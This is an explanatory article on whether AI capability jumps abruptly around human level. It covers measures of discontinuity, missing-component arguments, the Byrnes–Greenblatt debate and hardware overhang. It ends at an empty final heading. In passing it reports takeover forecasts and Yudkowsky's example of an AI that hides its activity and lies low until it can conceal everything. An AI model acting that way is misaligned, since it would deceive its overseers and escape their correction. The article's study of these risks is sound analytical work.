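# Sudden jumps in AI capability around human level: mechanisms and evidence

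## What counts as a jump, and how its size is measured

Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work about as well as people do. Some researchers expect AI capability to follow its earlier trend through this level, or to speed up gradually, so that somewhat weaker systems change much of the world before the strongest ones exist. Others expect capability to leap far above the trend at human level or soon after. Arguments for a leap rely mainly on two mechanisms. In the first, a nearly complete system does not work well until a small missing component is added. In the second, more computing power already exists than a better algorithm would need.

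The present debate began in 2008 with a long series of blog posts, later a book, by the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson expected AI to transform the world over decades, as industrial machinery did. Yudkowsky thought the passage from human-like to vastly superhuman AI would take between a few hours and a few years. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classed such "takeoffs" as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) or fast (minutes to days). Two sceptical pieces appeared within a day of each other in 2018. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, found no compelling argument for a large jump but left the question open. In *Takeoff speeds*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that someone will build a slightly worse version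 of a very powerful AI before anyone builds the powerful one. He and Yudkowsky debated that essay directly in September 2021. By November 2026 Christiano was predicting very rapid progress very soon, with a possible takeover by AI systems within six to twelve months, as Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. Very rapid progress can still be continuous, however, and much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating speed and suddenness as the same thing.

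A jump would matter first of all because it would reduce warning time. In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris 2020), Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, said that if change is gradual, people will probably meet mild versions of a safety problem before the extreme ones, and institutions will have some chance to prepare. He admitted that this guarantees little, since governments saw climate change coming and still handle it badly. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a forum post, collects a related objection from critics of Yudkowsky's later book with Nate Soares. They argue that if AI passes human level by small steps, developers can correct its goals as they go, so the book's claim that lessons from weaker systems will not carry over seems to require a jump somewhere.

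A jump's size also affects how far a single developer can lead its rivals. A company six months ahead normally leads by six months' worth of progress, but if a 50-year jump falls within those six months, it leads by 50 years' worth. AI Impacts judged that a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to overpower all competitors, arguably requires such a large jump.

### Progress counted in years

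A discontinuity is an abrupt advance far above what extrapolation of past progress would have predicted. Its size is the number of years by which the advance came early. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the calculation:

size of discontinuity = (new value − last value) ÷ yearly rate of past progress − years elapsed

Suppose a metric stands at 600 units and has been growing by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new development brings it to 800, although the trend predicted 610. At the old rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

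Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress makes it possible to compare things that have no common unit, such as bridge spans and chess ratings. In computer chess, AI Impacts found a jump in 2007 worth slightly more than five years of earlier progress. The jump is visible on a chart but too small to count as "moderate" in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which uses that term for 10 to 100 years of progress at once and "large" for at least 100. The investigation also calls a discontinuity "robust" when a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to lie well outside any plausible continuation. Applying this method to current AI models requires a broad measure of capability. One candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks.

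Because the formula subtracts the time elapsed, a century of stagnation followed by a sudden return to the old trend scores zero. AI Impacts also excludes the moment when a metric first rises above zero. Otherwise, a trivial change such as the first scooter of a new brand, which takes the number of such scooters from zero to one, would count as infinitely many years of progress.

That exclusion bears on a common argument about AI. Creating a model (training compute) usually takes far more computation than running one copy of it (inference compute). Whoever trains the first human-level system therefore probably has the hardware to run a great many copies straight away, and the number of human-level AI workers might go from zero to an enormous figure in days. AI Impacts answered that the same holds for nearly all software. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines at once, but on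 each of them it replaces a slightly worse audio player. So copying can magnify a jump in quality that has already happened, but it is hard to see how copying alone could cause one. This answer is good as long as a slightly worse AI system already existed and was widely used, which is what the two sides dispute.

The formula's result also depends heavily on a judgement about what the past trend was. AI Impacts normally fits a straight line or an exponential curve. The *Great Eastern*, a giant civilian steamship of the 1850s, came about 400 years early on an exponential trend fitted to the Royal Navy's largest warships. It was only 11 or 13 years early on a hyperbolic trend, where the growth rate rises as the quantity grows.

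### Level jumps, changes of rate and fast growth

Three patterns of progress are easy to confuse. A level jump is a one-off step above the trend, after which progress may continue at the old rate. A change of rate is a lasting increase in the speed of progress, with or without a step. Fast continuous growth is very rapid progress in which each new point follows the trend of the earlier ones. In the table, a metric starts at 100, and in the first three rows it initially grows by 10 units a year.

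| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 |
| Level jump | 100 | 110 | 120 | 330 | 340 | 350 |
| Change of rate | 100 | 110 | 120 | 160 | 200 | 240 |
| Fast but continuous | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 3,200 |

The level jump delivers 210 units in one year, or 21 years of progress at the old rate, so it is a 20-year discontinuity. Progress then continues at the old rate. With the change of rate, the first faster step delivers 40 units, or four years of progress in one, so it is a discontinuity of only three years. No single step comes near the ten-year threshold, but if the new rate lasts for a decade, the metric ends up 30 years ahead of the old trend. AI Impacts handles such cases by starting a new trend after two surprising points in a row, so that further points at the new rate count as normal.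 The last row contains no discontinuity, although by year 5 its value is far higher than those in the other three rows.

A single event can be both a jump and the start of faster progress. In 1956, the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft beat the airspeed record by 19 years' worth of progress, and the record then rose by about 129 miles per hour each year instead of 16.

Some forecasts of very dramatic change predict a change in the rate of progress rather than a jump. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of AI development, puts about 95 years of progress between an AI that is vastly better than the best human at AI research and one that is much better than the best human at everything. Its central dates for the two are only five months apart, November 2027 and April 2028, because by then AI speeds up research about 250-fold. The 80% range for the gap runs from 2.4 years of progress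 to a million, but the forecast has AI pass quickly through the intermediate levels rather than skip them. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, uses a similar measure for physical technology, asking how many years of progress at the old human pace fields like batteries and robotics will make in each calendar year once AI can do all their intellectual work.

Whether a feedback loop in which AI improves AI counts as a discontinuity depends partly on the definition. AI Impacts wrote that it strictly would not, because each step would come only a little faster than the last, but that the effect could be much the same for people living through it. The difference may not matter to someone worried about warning time, but it matters a lot to someone trying to learn from past trends, who could see acceleration early in a trend but would not see a jump in level coming.

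### Arriving at human level and what comes after

"Hard takeoff" has meant two different things, and writers often leave unclear which they mean. Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, named them "sudden emergence" and "explosive aftermath". Issawiki defines the sudden emergence hypothesis as a run of mostly inconsequential AI systems followed by a sudden jump to extremely capable ones. It describes explosive aftermath as the claim that once the first highly capable system exists, AI improves extremely rapidly to superintelligence, meaning a level far above human ability. In shorthand, the first is a discontinuity *to* AGI and the second is a discontinuity *from* AGI.

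In the interview with Lempel and colleagues, Garfinkel described sudden emergence as the "brain in a box" scenario, a phrase he borrowed from Yudkowsky. In this scenario, only narrow systems with little effect on the world exist for years. Then, over perhaps a day or a month, one system emerges that is about as able as a person along most dimensions. Garfinkel thought that classic accounts of AI risk took this lead-up for granted and focused their arguments on what came after it. He sketched an alternative of smooth expansion, in which AI systems take over more tasks each year while individual systems become more general.

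Neither hypothesis implies the other. AI could reach human level in small steps and then improve much faster because it had begun to do AI research itself. It could also reach human level abruptly and then improve at an ordinary pace, limited by hardware or slow experiments. An argument for one hypothesis therefore supports the other only if a further argument connects them.

Smooth expansion also blurs the line between them. People have many abilities, and a machine's strengths need not match theirs. Garfinkel noted that by the time a single system can do everything a person can, it may already far outperform people at most tasks. AI would then reach human level over a period of time, at different points for different skills. The feedback loop might begin during that period, once AI is good enough at AI research and well before it matches people at everything else. In September 2026 Geoffrey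 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, as Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close*. Their warning does not depend on human-level AI emerging suddenly beforehand.

### Christiano's test of world output

Christiano defined takeoff speed by world economic output so that the test would not depend on anyone's definition of intelligence. He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a passage in which he expects AI good enough for something like 50% annual growth to come before AI good enough for 100%, probably by years. A slow takeoff in his sense would therefore still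 be fast by ordinary standards, and in Bostrom's scheme a takeoff lasting a few years would count as moderate rather than slow.

History mostly fits the pattern. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* looked for exceptions, meaning times when output doubled in some number of years without first doubling in four times as many. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC, and very likely another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, where the records are sparse. The Industrial Revolution fits the pattern.

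A calculation in *a slow takeoff might still look fast* shows that the test is less closely tied to continuity than it looks. The calculation assumes that AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, that human output stays at 100, and that AI output triples every year. AI output of about 1, 4, 11, 33, 100 and 300 in successive years then gives total output of 101, 104, 111, 133, 200 and 400. Total output first doubles within a single year in the last step, from 200 to 400. Over the previous four years it rose from 101 to 200, which would be a full doubling with a little ordinary human growth. The takeoff therefore counts as slow, even though AI went from 1% of the economy to 75% in five years.

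If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output reaches only 12.5, because a total of 112.5 becomes 225 a year later. No four-year doubling has happened by then, so the takeoff counts as fast. AI output follows a perfect exponential in both cases, but the takeoff is fast only if that output grows more than roughly threefold per year.

Yudkowsky objected to the output test for a different reason. In his exchange with Christiano, he said he expected world economic growth to stay near 5% a year until AI abruptly killed everyone, with no period of much faster growth first. Regulation might keep self-driving cars off the roads, and once a vaccine takes a day to design, designing it in an hour adds little to output. On that view, economic growth can stay steady while AI capability rises, so the output test would detect the end of the process but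 not the rise in capability leading up to it.

### How the metric changes the answer

The same progress can be smooth by one measure and abrupt by another. Nuclear weapons are the standard example. AI Impacts found that they put the energy released per unit weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of trend. It found no clear progress in energy per dollar, though its evidence there was weak.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the point for AI with an invented scale. It supposes that an AI's effective IQ triples every year and that nobody can measure it well. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports an improvement on some benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society is transformed, although the underlying growth rate is the same. AI has then crossed a payoff threshold, a point at which steady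 technical improvement produces a sudden change in usefulness or power. Yudkowsky's own example was an AI that has reason to lie low while it can hide only 95% of what it is doing, but can act once it can hide everything.

One can always find some metric that jumps, though. AI Impacts gives the trivial example of weekly seltzer deliveries to one researcher's street, which rose sharply when her household found a cheap grocer. The group therefore looked for measures that people care about and have worked to improve. It argued that a new ability important enough to revolutionise the economy would also affect broad measures with a long history, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, and that such measures rarely jump.

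Yudkowsky denied that broad measures have to behave this well. He said that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, broke the trend in playing strength even though it contained few new ideas compared with earlier AI. He added that no one had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. These cases show that a small technical difference can have a large practical effect. But each is a single product in a single field, picked because it stood out, and human-level AI by definition covers many fields. A jump at human level would require performance to leap across most kinds of intellectual work at about the same time, so people who expect one look for a component that all of that work depends on.

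## The argument that one missing component holds everything back

Some machines barely work until their last part is in place. People who expect AI to jump in capability at human level often think that most of what intelligence needs already exists, or soon will, and that performance will leap in the same way when someone supplies the rest. They disagree about how large the missing part is, and about whether a jump requires one.

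### Insights, gears and thresholds

In the "secret sauce" version, one large insight into intelligence remains undiscovered, and finding it would improve performance on tasks of every kind. Christiano replied in *Takeoff speeds* that technologies have seldom developed this way. He considered past AI applications the closest comparison and said they had owed relatively little to key insights. In a written exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky answered with examples that included fission weapons, the Wright brothers' aircraft and the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. He also named AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, but by his own description its makers combined many pieces that already had precedents in the field. That example supports a different claim, that performance can jump when someone combines known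 parts.

In the "missing gear" version of the argument, the missing component can be small. *Missing gear for intelligence*, a page on Issawiki, quotes Yudkowsky's comparison with a machine that loses a few simple gears, which may be 2% of its mass but can reduce its performance by far more than 2%. His example was feral children, who grow up without the shallow but important mental habits that other people pick up from their culture. In his exchange with Christiano, he imagined an AI system with perception, imagination, a library of concepts, and memories for events and skills, all of which he credits to chimpanzees. The system works once someone adds reflection, the ability to examine its own thinking, and its owner can then immediately make it 100 times larger by using 100 times as many chips.

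Yudkowsky's position is hard to pin down. According to the Issawiki page, he sometimes writes of deep secrets still to be found in computational neuroscience, but elsewhere he says that a developer only seven days ahead could gain an unbeatable lead. The difference affects who might win, because a small final part favours the leading developers, who already have the rest of the machine, whereas a large insight could come from almost anyone. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, thought that even small design changes might favour an outsider. He reasoned that the mathematician John von Neumann's brain must have had nearly the same architecture as an ordinary professor's, so a comparable improvement in AI might take only a few tweaks, which a small project could find first through luck or talent. But nobody knows how many changes separate two such brains.

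Christiano uses the label "understanding is discontinuous" for the idea that comprehension may jump from very little to almost everything because all subjects are tangled up with one another. He wrote that he did not yet understand the argument and was unsure there was anything in it. Yudkowsky replied that he did not hold this view either. He thinks a core of abilities shaped by a few narrow problems, such as chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, can also work on very different problems, such as building spaceships. However, he did remark that many abilities seemed to click at once between GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models.

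A payoff threshold does not require a missing part. *Missing gear for intelligence* describes a hypothetical AI that is useless for AI research at an IQ of 30 but helpful at 35, because it can finally automate one particular part of the work. Yudkowsky's example was a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron leads on average to *k* neutrons in the next generation, so the number of neutrons is multiplied by *k*ⁿ after *n* generations. Over 10,000 generations, the number falls to about 1/22,000 of its original value if *k* is 0.999 and grows about 22,000-fold if *k* is 1.001. Over the first 100 generations, however, the two cases differ by only about 22%. Crossing the threshold therefore produces a sudden change only if many generations fit into the relevant period. For AI that improves AI, this depends on how quickly one round of improvement follows another.

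### A product of five components

The missing gear argument assumes that components multiply. Suppose that an AI's capability is the product of five qualities, each between 0 and 1:

capability = q₁ × q₂ × q₃ × q₄ × q₅

If four of the components are at 0.9 and the fifth is at 0.05, capability is only 0.03. Perfecting the first four would raise it to just 0.05. Raising the fifth alone to 0.9 would lift capability to 0.59, eighteen times the starting value. Yudkowsky similarly argued that an AI with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the final system's intelligence.

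Gradualists can answer within the same model. Before anyone builds a good fifth component, someone will probably build a poor one.

| Quality of the fifth component | Capability | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (almost absent) | 0.03 | |
| 0.3 (crude workaround) | 0.20 | sixfold |
| 0.9 (good) | 0.59 | threefold |

With the workaround, the final step multiplies capability by 3 instead of 18. Developers also have a strong reason to look for workarounds, because improving the fifth component from 0.05 to 0.10 doubles capability, while improving one of the others from 0.9 to 1 adds only 11%. Christiano made a similar argument about universality, the ability to learn anything given enough time. If universality is so useful, designers will accept higher costs or lower speed to get it early, so the first universal systems will be weak. Yudkowsky found this plausible but doubted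 that the weak stage would last long, since someone could soon run the same system with 100 times more computing power.

The faster capability was already growing, the fewer years of progress either step represents, and the harder it is for any one component to put the field far above trend. If capability had been doubling every two years, an eighteenfold gain would equal about eight years of progress and a threefold gain about three. Even the eighteenfold gain would then fall short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity. If capability had been growing by 10% a year, the same gains would equal about 30 and 12 years.

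Multiplying the components' strengths together is only an assumption. If strengths can make up for weaknesses, an average describes the system better, and repairing the fifth component raises capability only from 0.73 to 0.90. Tasks also differ in which components they need, and capability on a task that doesn't use the fifth is already 0.66 before the repair. An AI with a missing component should therefore be very good at some tasks and hopeless at others, and the tasks it does well could bring in a lot of money before any jump.

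The same model shows why developers might neglect a component until late. If the other four components are at 0.3, raising the fifth from 0.05 to 0.9 adds less than 0.01 to capability, compared with 0.56 when they are at 0.9. An Alignment Forum discussion, *Are there simple changes to chimps*, similarly raises the possibility that the beginnings of culture are not very useful to a species until its other abilities are close to human level.

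### Whether simple or valuable inventions cause jumps

AI Impacts gave several reasons to suspect that intelligence is simple, including that evolution found it relatively quickly and that the mental moves needed to play Go might be enough for a large class of other intellectual work. A simple technology takes few steps to discover, so if it is also valuable, each step should bring a large gain. AI Impacts countered that people have invented many simple things and large jumps have still been rare, so simplicity cannot raise the odds of a jump by much. This is a good reason to start from a low estimate, but it is less convincing for intelligence, which would do nearly every job, while most simple inventions do only one.

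The group's reply to payoff thresholds is more original. When people know that a large gain is available, they generally spend more to reach it until the cost has used up most of the gain. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets travelled faster than 500 metres per second, and today's guns manage 100. Manufacturers would be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times more to make a gun that passed the threshold. Buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price, so value for money would hardly jump.

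This argument is a reason to doubt jumps in value for money, but not jumps in capability. AI Impacts noted that the speed of the bullets might still jump. People who worry about losing control of an AI care about what it can do, and its high price would not reassure them much. The argument also works only if manufacturers know where the threshold is, and a note on the Issawiki page raises the question of whether AI Impacts assumed this. Early aviators knew how wide the Atlantic was, but nobody knows what level of ability would let an AI carry out research unaided, so nobody can work out how much to spend on reaching it. AI Impacts called its argument theoretical and named only one supporting case, nuclear weapons, whose jump did not clearly extend to cost-effectiveness.

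### Replacing people one task at a time

A machine that replaces a person must be good enough at every skill the job requires. By the time its weakest skill is adequate, its others may be far beyond human level. AI Impacts calls this the "uneven skills" argument and gives the example of self-driving cars, which may detect bicycles much better than people do by the time they are safe enough for general use. Bicycle safety could then jump as the cars spread. The group replied that the same thing should happen whenever one kind of process replaces another, but large jumps are uncommon even though such replacements happen often.

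AI Impacts added that people can usually use a machine's strengths before the machine can replace them, as drivers already do with computer navigation. In the product model, a person supplies the missing fifth component. An AI that plans badly can still do most of a project if someone else does the planning. This kind of human help is probably the most important reason a missing component might not lead to a jump, but it does not always work. AI Impacts conceded that a human driver cannot benefit from a computer's speed if the computer cannot drive safely.

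The "human-competition threshold" is a payoff threshold specific to AI. In a world run by humans, a machine slightly better than a worker may be worth far more than one slightly worse, even if nothing else is special about human level. AI Impacts answered that there is no single threshold, because people vary widely in skill and the gap between people and machines differs from task to task. It would reconsider if the human range proved very narrow in some ability that matters everywhere. Differences among tasks also make AI's overall effect grow gradually only if the tasks do not share a missing component. If one weakness, such as an inability to work for weeks without supervision, keeps AI from doing most jobs, fixing it could make AI competitive in all of them at about the same time.

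A new technology can also "start high" on a measure that did not exist before it. The first aeroplane did not fly far or fast, but it was already 40 feet wide, and its builders did not have to start with a tiny version. Human-level AI might start high on measures that matter if, like a word processor, it is useless when half finished. AI Impacts said that it did not understand the basis for this claim well enough to explain it, though multiplying components would provide one. It saw no sign that technologies that became very important had begun with larger jumps than others. It also noted that if an ideal AI would be much smarter than a person, then human intelligence is an example of a lesser general intelligence that works.

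### Byrnes's case for an undiscovered algorithm

Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) is the fullest recent argument for a large missing insight. Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that large language models (LLMs) lack. He argues that developers are making up for its absence with huge amounts of computing power and engineering.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm built from about 100 million repeating units. The genome that specifies the whole brain is small. Yet this one design, without being changed for each new job, has allowed people to invent farming and computers, and it lets a person learn to steer an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours. Researchers have proposed dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but none has produced a simulation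 that can do these things, so Byrnes concludes that an important learning algorithm remains undiscovered. His proposed test of real general intelligence is whether an AI can write a business plan, found a company and build it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. He expects LLMs will never be able to carry out projects of this kind.

Once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, he expects that reaching superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research. He contrasts this with the AI 2027 scenario, in which the same progress takes millions of person-years. He estimates that this stage will last zero to two years, and he does not rule out a single training run reaching superintelligence. He thinks a human-level system might need only one gaming graphics chip, even for training, and about a thousandth of the computation that developers were using to train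 LLMs in 2022. These estimates do not depend on AI improving itself, which would shorten the period further.

Byrnes expects so little work to remain at the end because he thinks the new AI will learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. Such a system is unimpressive for most of its development, and there is no particular reason for it to stop at human level. LLMs, by contrast, get most of their ability from imitating human text, which makes them useful early but, in his view, limits them to roughly what people already know. The new AI would also attract little money or attention until it could do things that LLMs cannot. Byrnes thinks any obstacle on its path to superintelligence would already have kept it from being impressive. He challenges gradualists to name a bottleneck that permits impressive results but then holds up progress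 for hundreds of person-years.

If a new kind of AI improves steadily until it overtakes LLMs, the best available AI starts improving faster at that point, but its level does not jump. A jump in level requires the new kind to pass LLMs by a wide margin in one step, as in the case of the single decisive training run.

### Objections to Byrnes

One objection is that someone would already have found such a valuable algorithm. Byrnes grants that highly profitable technologies rarely appear in a sudden breakthrough that could have come many years earlier, but he lists exceptions, including wheeled suitcases, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. The suitcases and the bat show that people can overlook a cheap improvement for a long time, but not that finding one produces a leap as large as he expects from AI.

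Byrnes also mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture still open in 2025 despite a $1 million prize, and said that its proof might turn out to be elegant in hindsight. He was arguing that a large reward does not guarantee a quick discovery, even of something simple. LLMs might also find the better learning algorithm themselves, in which case AI would already be changing the world when the breakthrough came. Byrnes doubts this because he expects LLMs to remain everyday research aids comparable to Google. He added that he was not sure he cared, since his concern was what would happen after the discovery.

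Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote the most detailed reply in the comments on the essay. He expects a weaker version of any new approach to come first, probably on a very large computing cluster and perhaps in combination with LLMs. He thinks that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. He also argues that an approach with a simple core can take a long time to develop. A 30-page guide could convey much of what makes modern LLMs work, he said, yet reaching that point took many years. In answer to the challenge about bottlenecks, he said that an early version might use computation 1,000 times less efficiently than the brain, and that closing that gap would take a while.

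They also disagree about whether imitation learning could make progress more gradual. Greenblatt expects developers to add it to a brain-like system to make the system useful sooner. Byrnes thinks it would hinder the system. A person who hears a baffling remark asks what it means, whereas an LLM trained on the remark learns to produce it in similar contexts.

AlphaZero supports Byrnes's argument less than it first appears to. Greenblatt estimated that going from skilled to strongly superhuman play would take 30 to 300 times more computation. He defined these levels as 2 and 7.5 standard deviations above the median human player, and assumed that each tenfold increase in computation adds 2 to 4 standard deviations. For general AI at about the level of the best humans, he expected a tenfold increase to add only 1.2 standard deviations. At that rate, the same gain of 5.5 standard deviations would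 take roughly 40,000 times more computation.

Another commenter objected that evolution proceeds by small steps, each of which must be useful on its own, so the brain's algorithm cannot be all or nothing. It might consist of, say, 20 separate innovations, with the first few giving a modest AI and the rest taking a lot more work. Someone replied that engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder engines that worked, but a person who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in. Yudkowsky, in a passage that *Missing gear for intelligence* quotes, also accepted that evolution cannot literally have had a missing gear. A missing gear is therefore more likely for researchers who copy a finished design, for example by reverse-engineering the cortex, than for companies that keep improving a product that already works.

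The simple core may also be in use already. One commenter on Byrnes's essay noted that several alternatives to the transformer, such as RWKV and Mamba, match it without substantially exceeding it. This suggests that the designs share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale, although another commenter replied that the whole approach could be the bottleneck. AI Impacts had also considered that today's methods might already be the one algorithm. In that case, the remaining task is probably to gather enough hardware, which is traditionally expected to produce continuous progress.

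Greenblatt put the chance of the "basement" scenario at about 3%. He defined it as a small team, with the equivalent of fewer than 32 Nvidia H100 chips, going from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group has built powerful AI. He thought smaller jumps were much more likely, giving about a 10% chance to a sudden advance worth at least two years of AI progress happening before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20% to one happening at any time before extreme superintelligence. Christiano still gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

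### What would count as evidence

The versions of the argument lead to different expectations, so the same observation can support one and leave another untouched.

| Version | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Secret sauce | One new method brings years' worth of progress in many unrelated fields with no more computation | Existing methods, improved bit by bit, pass tests such as running a company unaided |
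| Missing gear | A small addition transforms a system, and cruder versions of it did almost nothing | Crude versions already deliver much of the gain |
| Understanding is discontinuous | Many unrelated skills appear together while training proceeds steadily | Skills appear at widely separate times |
| Payoff threshold | Usefulness leaps while technical scores rise smoothly | Usefulness rises in step with the scores |
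| Human-competition threshold | AI passes from below ordinary workers to above the best in one short step, in most fields | AI spends years within the human range, at different points in different fields |

Missing gears are the easiest of these to look for, because developers can remove a component from a working system or compare versions of it. One candidate is the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The secret sauce is much harder to test before someone finds it. AI Impacts said it would find the argument compelling if there were strong reasons to think intelligence is unusually simple compared with other inventions, and if very simple inventions turned out to cause jumps after all. Steady progress in LLMs is only weak evidence against Byrnes's view, because he expects them to keep improving until something else replaces them.

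Greenblatt found one observation that helps decide between the two sides. Gradualists had predicted massive investment in AI before it reached human level, while the "basement" view made almost no prediction about investment. The investment happened, and he counted it as evidence of about two to one for the gradualists. That would lower a 50% belief in the basement view to 33%, but a 90% belief only to 82%.

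## The argument that hardware is waiting for better software

Discovering a missing algorithm would have a bigger effect if the computers needed to exploit it already existed, because its discoverers could scale it up at once instead of waiting years for more chips. Writers call this a hardware overhang, or sometimes a computing overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) contrasts it with the case where the software comes before the hardware is cheap, so the first powerful AI is very expensive and stays rare for a while.

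The size of an overhang is a ratio:

overhang = computing power available ÷ computing power needed

If a new system needs a tenth of its developer's machines, the overhang is 10. If the developer can quickly rent enough machines to have ten times as many, the overhang is 100. The figure depends on whether "available" hardware means one developer's machines or every suitable chip in the world, and whether "needed" hardware means what it takes to train a system or to run it.

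### Why late software could mean a sharper change

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined a forecast by several AI researchers. Processing power greater than the human brain's would become cheap within several decades, and human-level software would probably follow within another two, so human-level AI would probably exist before 2060. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), his summary of the argument, Sandberg noted that critics usually attacked the step from hardware to software. Computing capacity had grown about a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science about 20-fold, but AI had improved far less. He suspected that progress depended on rare insights and on experiments that had to be done in sequence. Ten thousand people working on such a problem for one year would probably get less far than a thousand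 working for ten.

If hardware is the limit, someone builds human-level AI as soon as the largest affordable computer can run it. That leaves little computing power for extra copies, and further growth has to wait for more hardware. If software is the limit, hardware keeps improving long after it is powerful enough to run a human-level AI. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, a 20-year delay in software creates an overhang of about 1,000 times the computing power needed, and a 40-year delay creates one of about a million times. Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently that human-level AI will arrive late and then develop smoothly.

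He thought a late, sharp change would also be more dangerous, because a long run of disappointing results would leave most societies unprepared. To avoid this, he considered deliberately slowing the improvement of chips, but asked who would want to do that. He also considered speeding up brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a human brain on a computer, so that it would arrive while hardware was still scarce. But emulation might have to wait for discoveries in neuroscience, and then it would have its own overhang.

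Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, described what the spare hardware might do. Once the software existed, people could copy it from computer to computer until AIs outnumbered humans, and each copy might think thousands or millions of times faster than a person. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put the idea into a general formula, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises:

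rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Bostrom thought recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system smarter, might be low around human level, partly because a project could grow by orders of magnitude just by buying hardware. But a project can use up this overhang of available hardware only once. After that, growth again depends on new chips and better methods, so an overhang by itself produces a jump in capability but no lasting change in how fast capability grows.

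### How many copies the training chips could run

Sandberg expected that if hardware was the limit, there would be few spare copies of an AI. This expectation does not hold for today's models, because training a model takes far more computation than running it.

Consider a dense model, which uses all its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for every token, a word or piece of a word. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so running a model with N parameters costs about 2N operations per token. Training costs about three times as much per token, because the computer must also work out how to adjust each parameter. Training on D tokens therefore costs about 6ND operations. Spent on running the model instead, the same budget would produce

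6ND ÷ 2N = 3D tokens

The size of the model cancels out. Suppose D is 20 trillion and a digital worker produces 10 tokens a second. The compute used for training could then generate 60 trillion tokens, which is 6 trillion seconds of work, or about 190,000 worker-years. If training took three months, the same machines could run about 760,000 copies at once. The copies work around the clock, so each worker-year contains more than four human working years of 2,000 hours.

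*Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* includes a similar toy calculation, in which the training chips can perform 40 million forward passes per second. A forward pass is one run of the model, and in a language model it normally produces one token. The figures above imply 7.6 million passes per second, about a fifth as many.

Changing the assumptions makes a much bigger difference:

| Assumptions | Copies |
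|---|---|
| As above | 760,000 |
| Training took a year instead of three months | 190,000 |
| The chips are a tenth as efficient at generating text as at training | 76,000 |
| Each worker needs 1,000 tokens a second | 7,600 |
| Each worker needs 1,000 tokens a second, at a tenth of the efficiency | 760 |

The calculation may overestimate the number of copies for three reasons. Generating text is often less efficient than training because a model produces its tokens one after another, and the chips spend much of their time fetching data from memory. A worker might also need 1,000 tokens a second if it reasons at length before each action or tries every task many times. Finally, the calculation ignores the extra computation needed to handle long documents. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes, may make the estimate too low. It can add a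 lot of training compute without adding to D, and more compute can run more copies.

The bottom rows of the table could well describe the first human-level system. Developers can improve a model's results by letting it reason for longer, so AI may first reach human level at a very high running cost. Few copies would then run at first, and their number would grow as engineers cut the cost.

The 760,000 copies would also be worth less than 760,000 different people. They would share the same weaknesses, and Sandberg's point about researchers applies to them too. When the steps of a problem must be done in order, extra copies help much less than faster ones, in AI research or any other field.

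### Whether the hardware is really waiting

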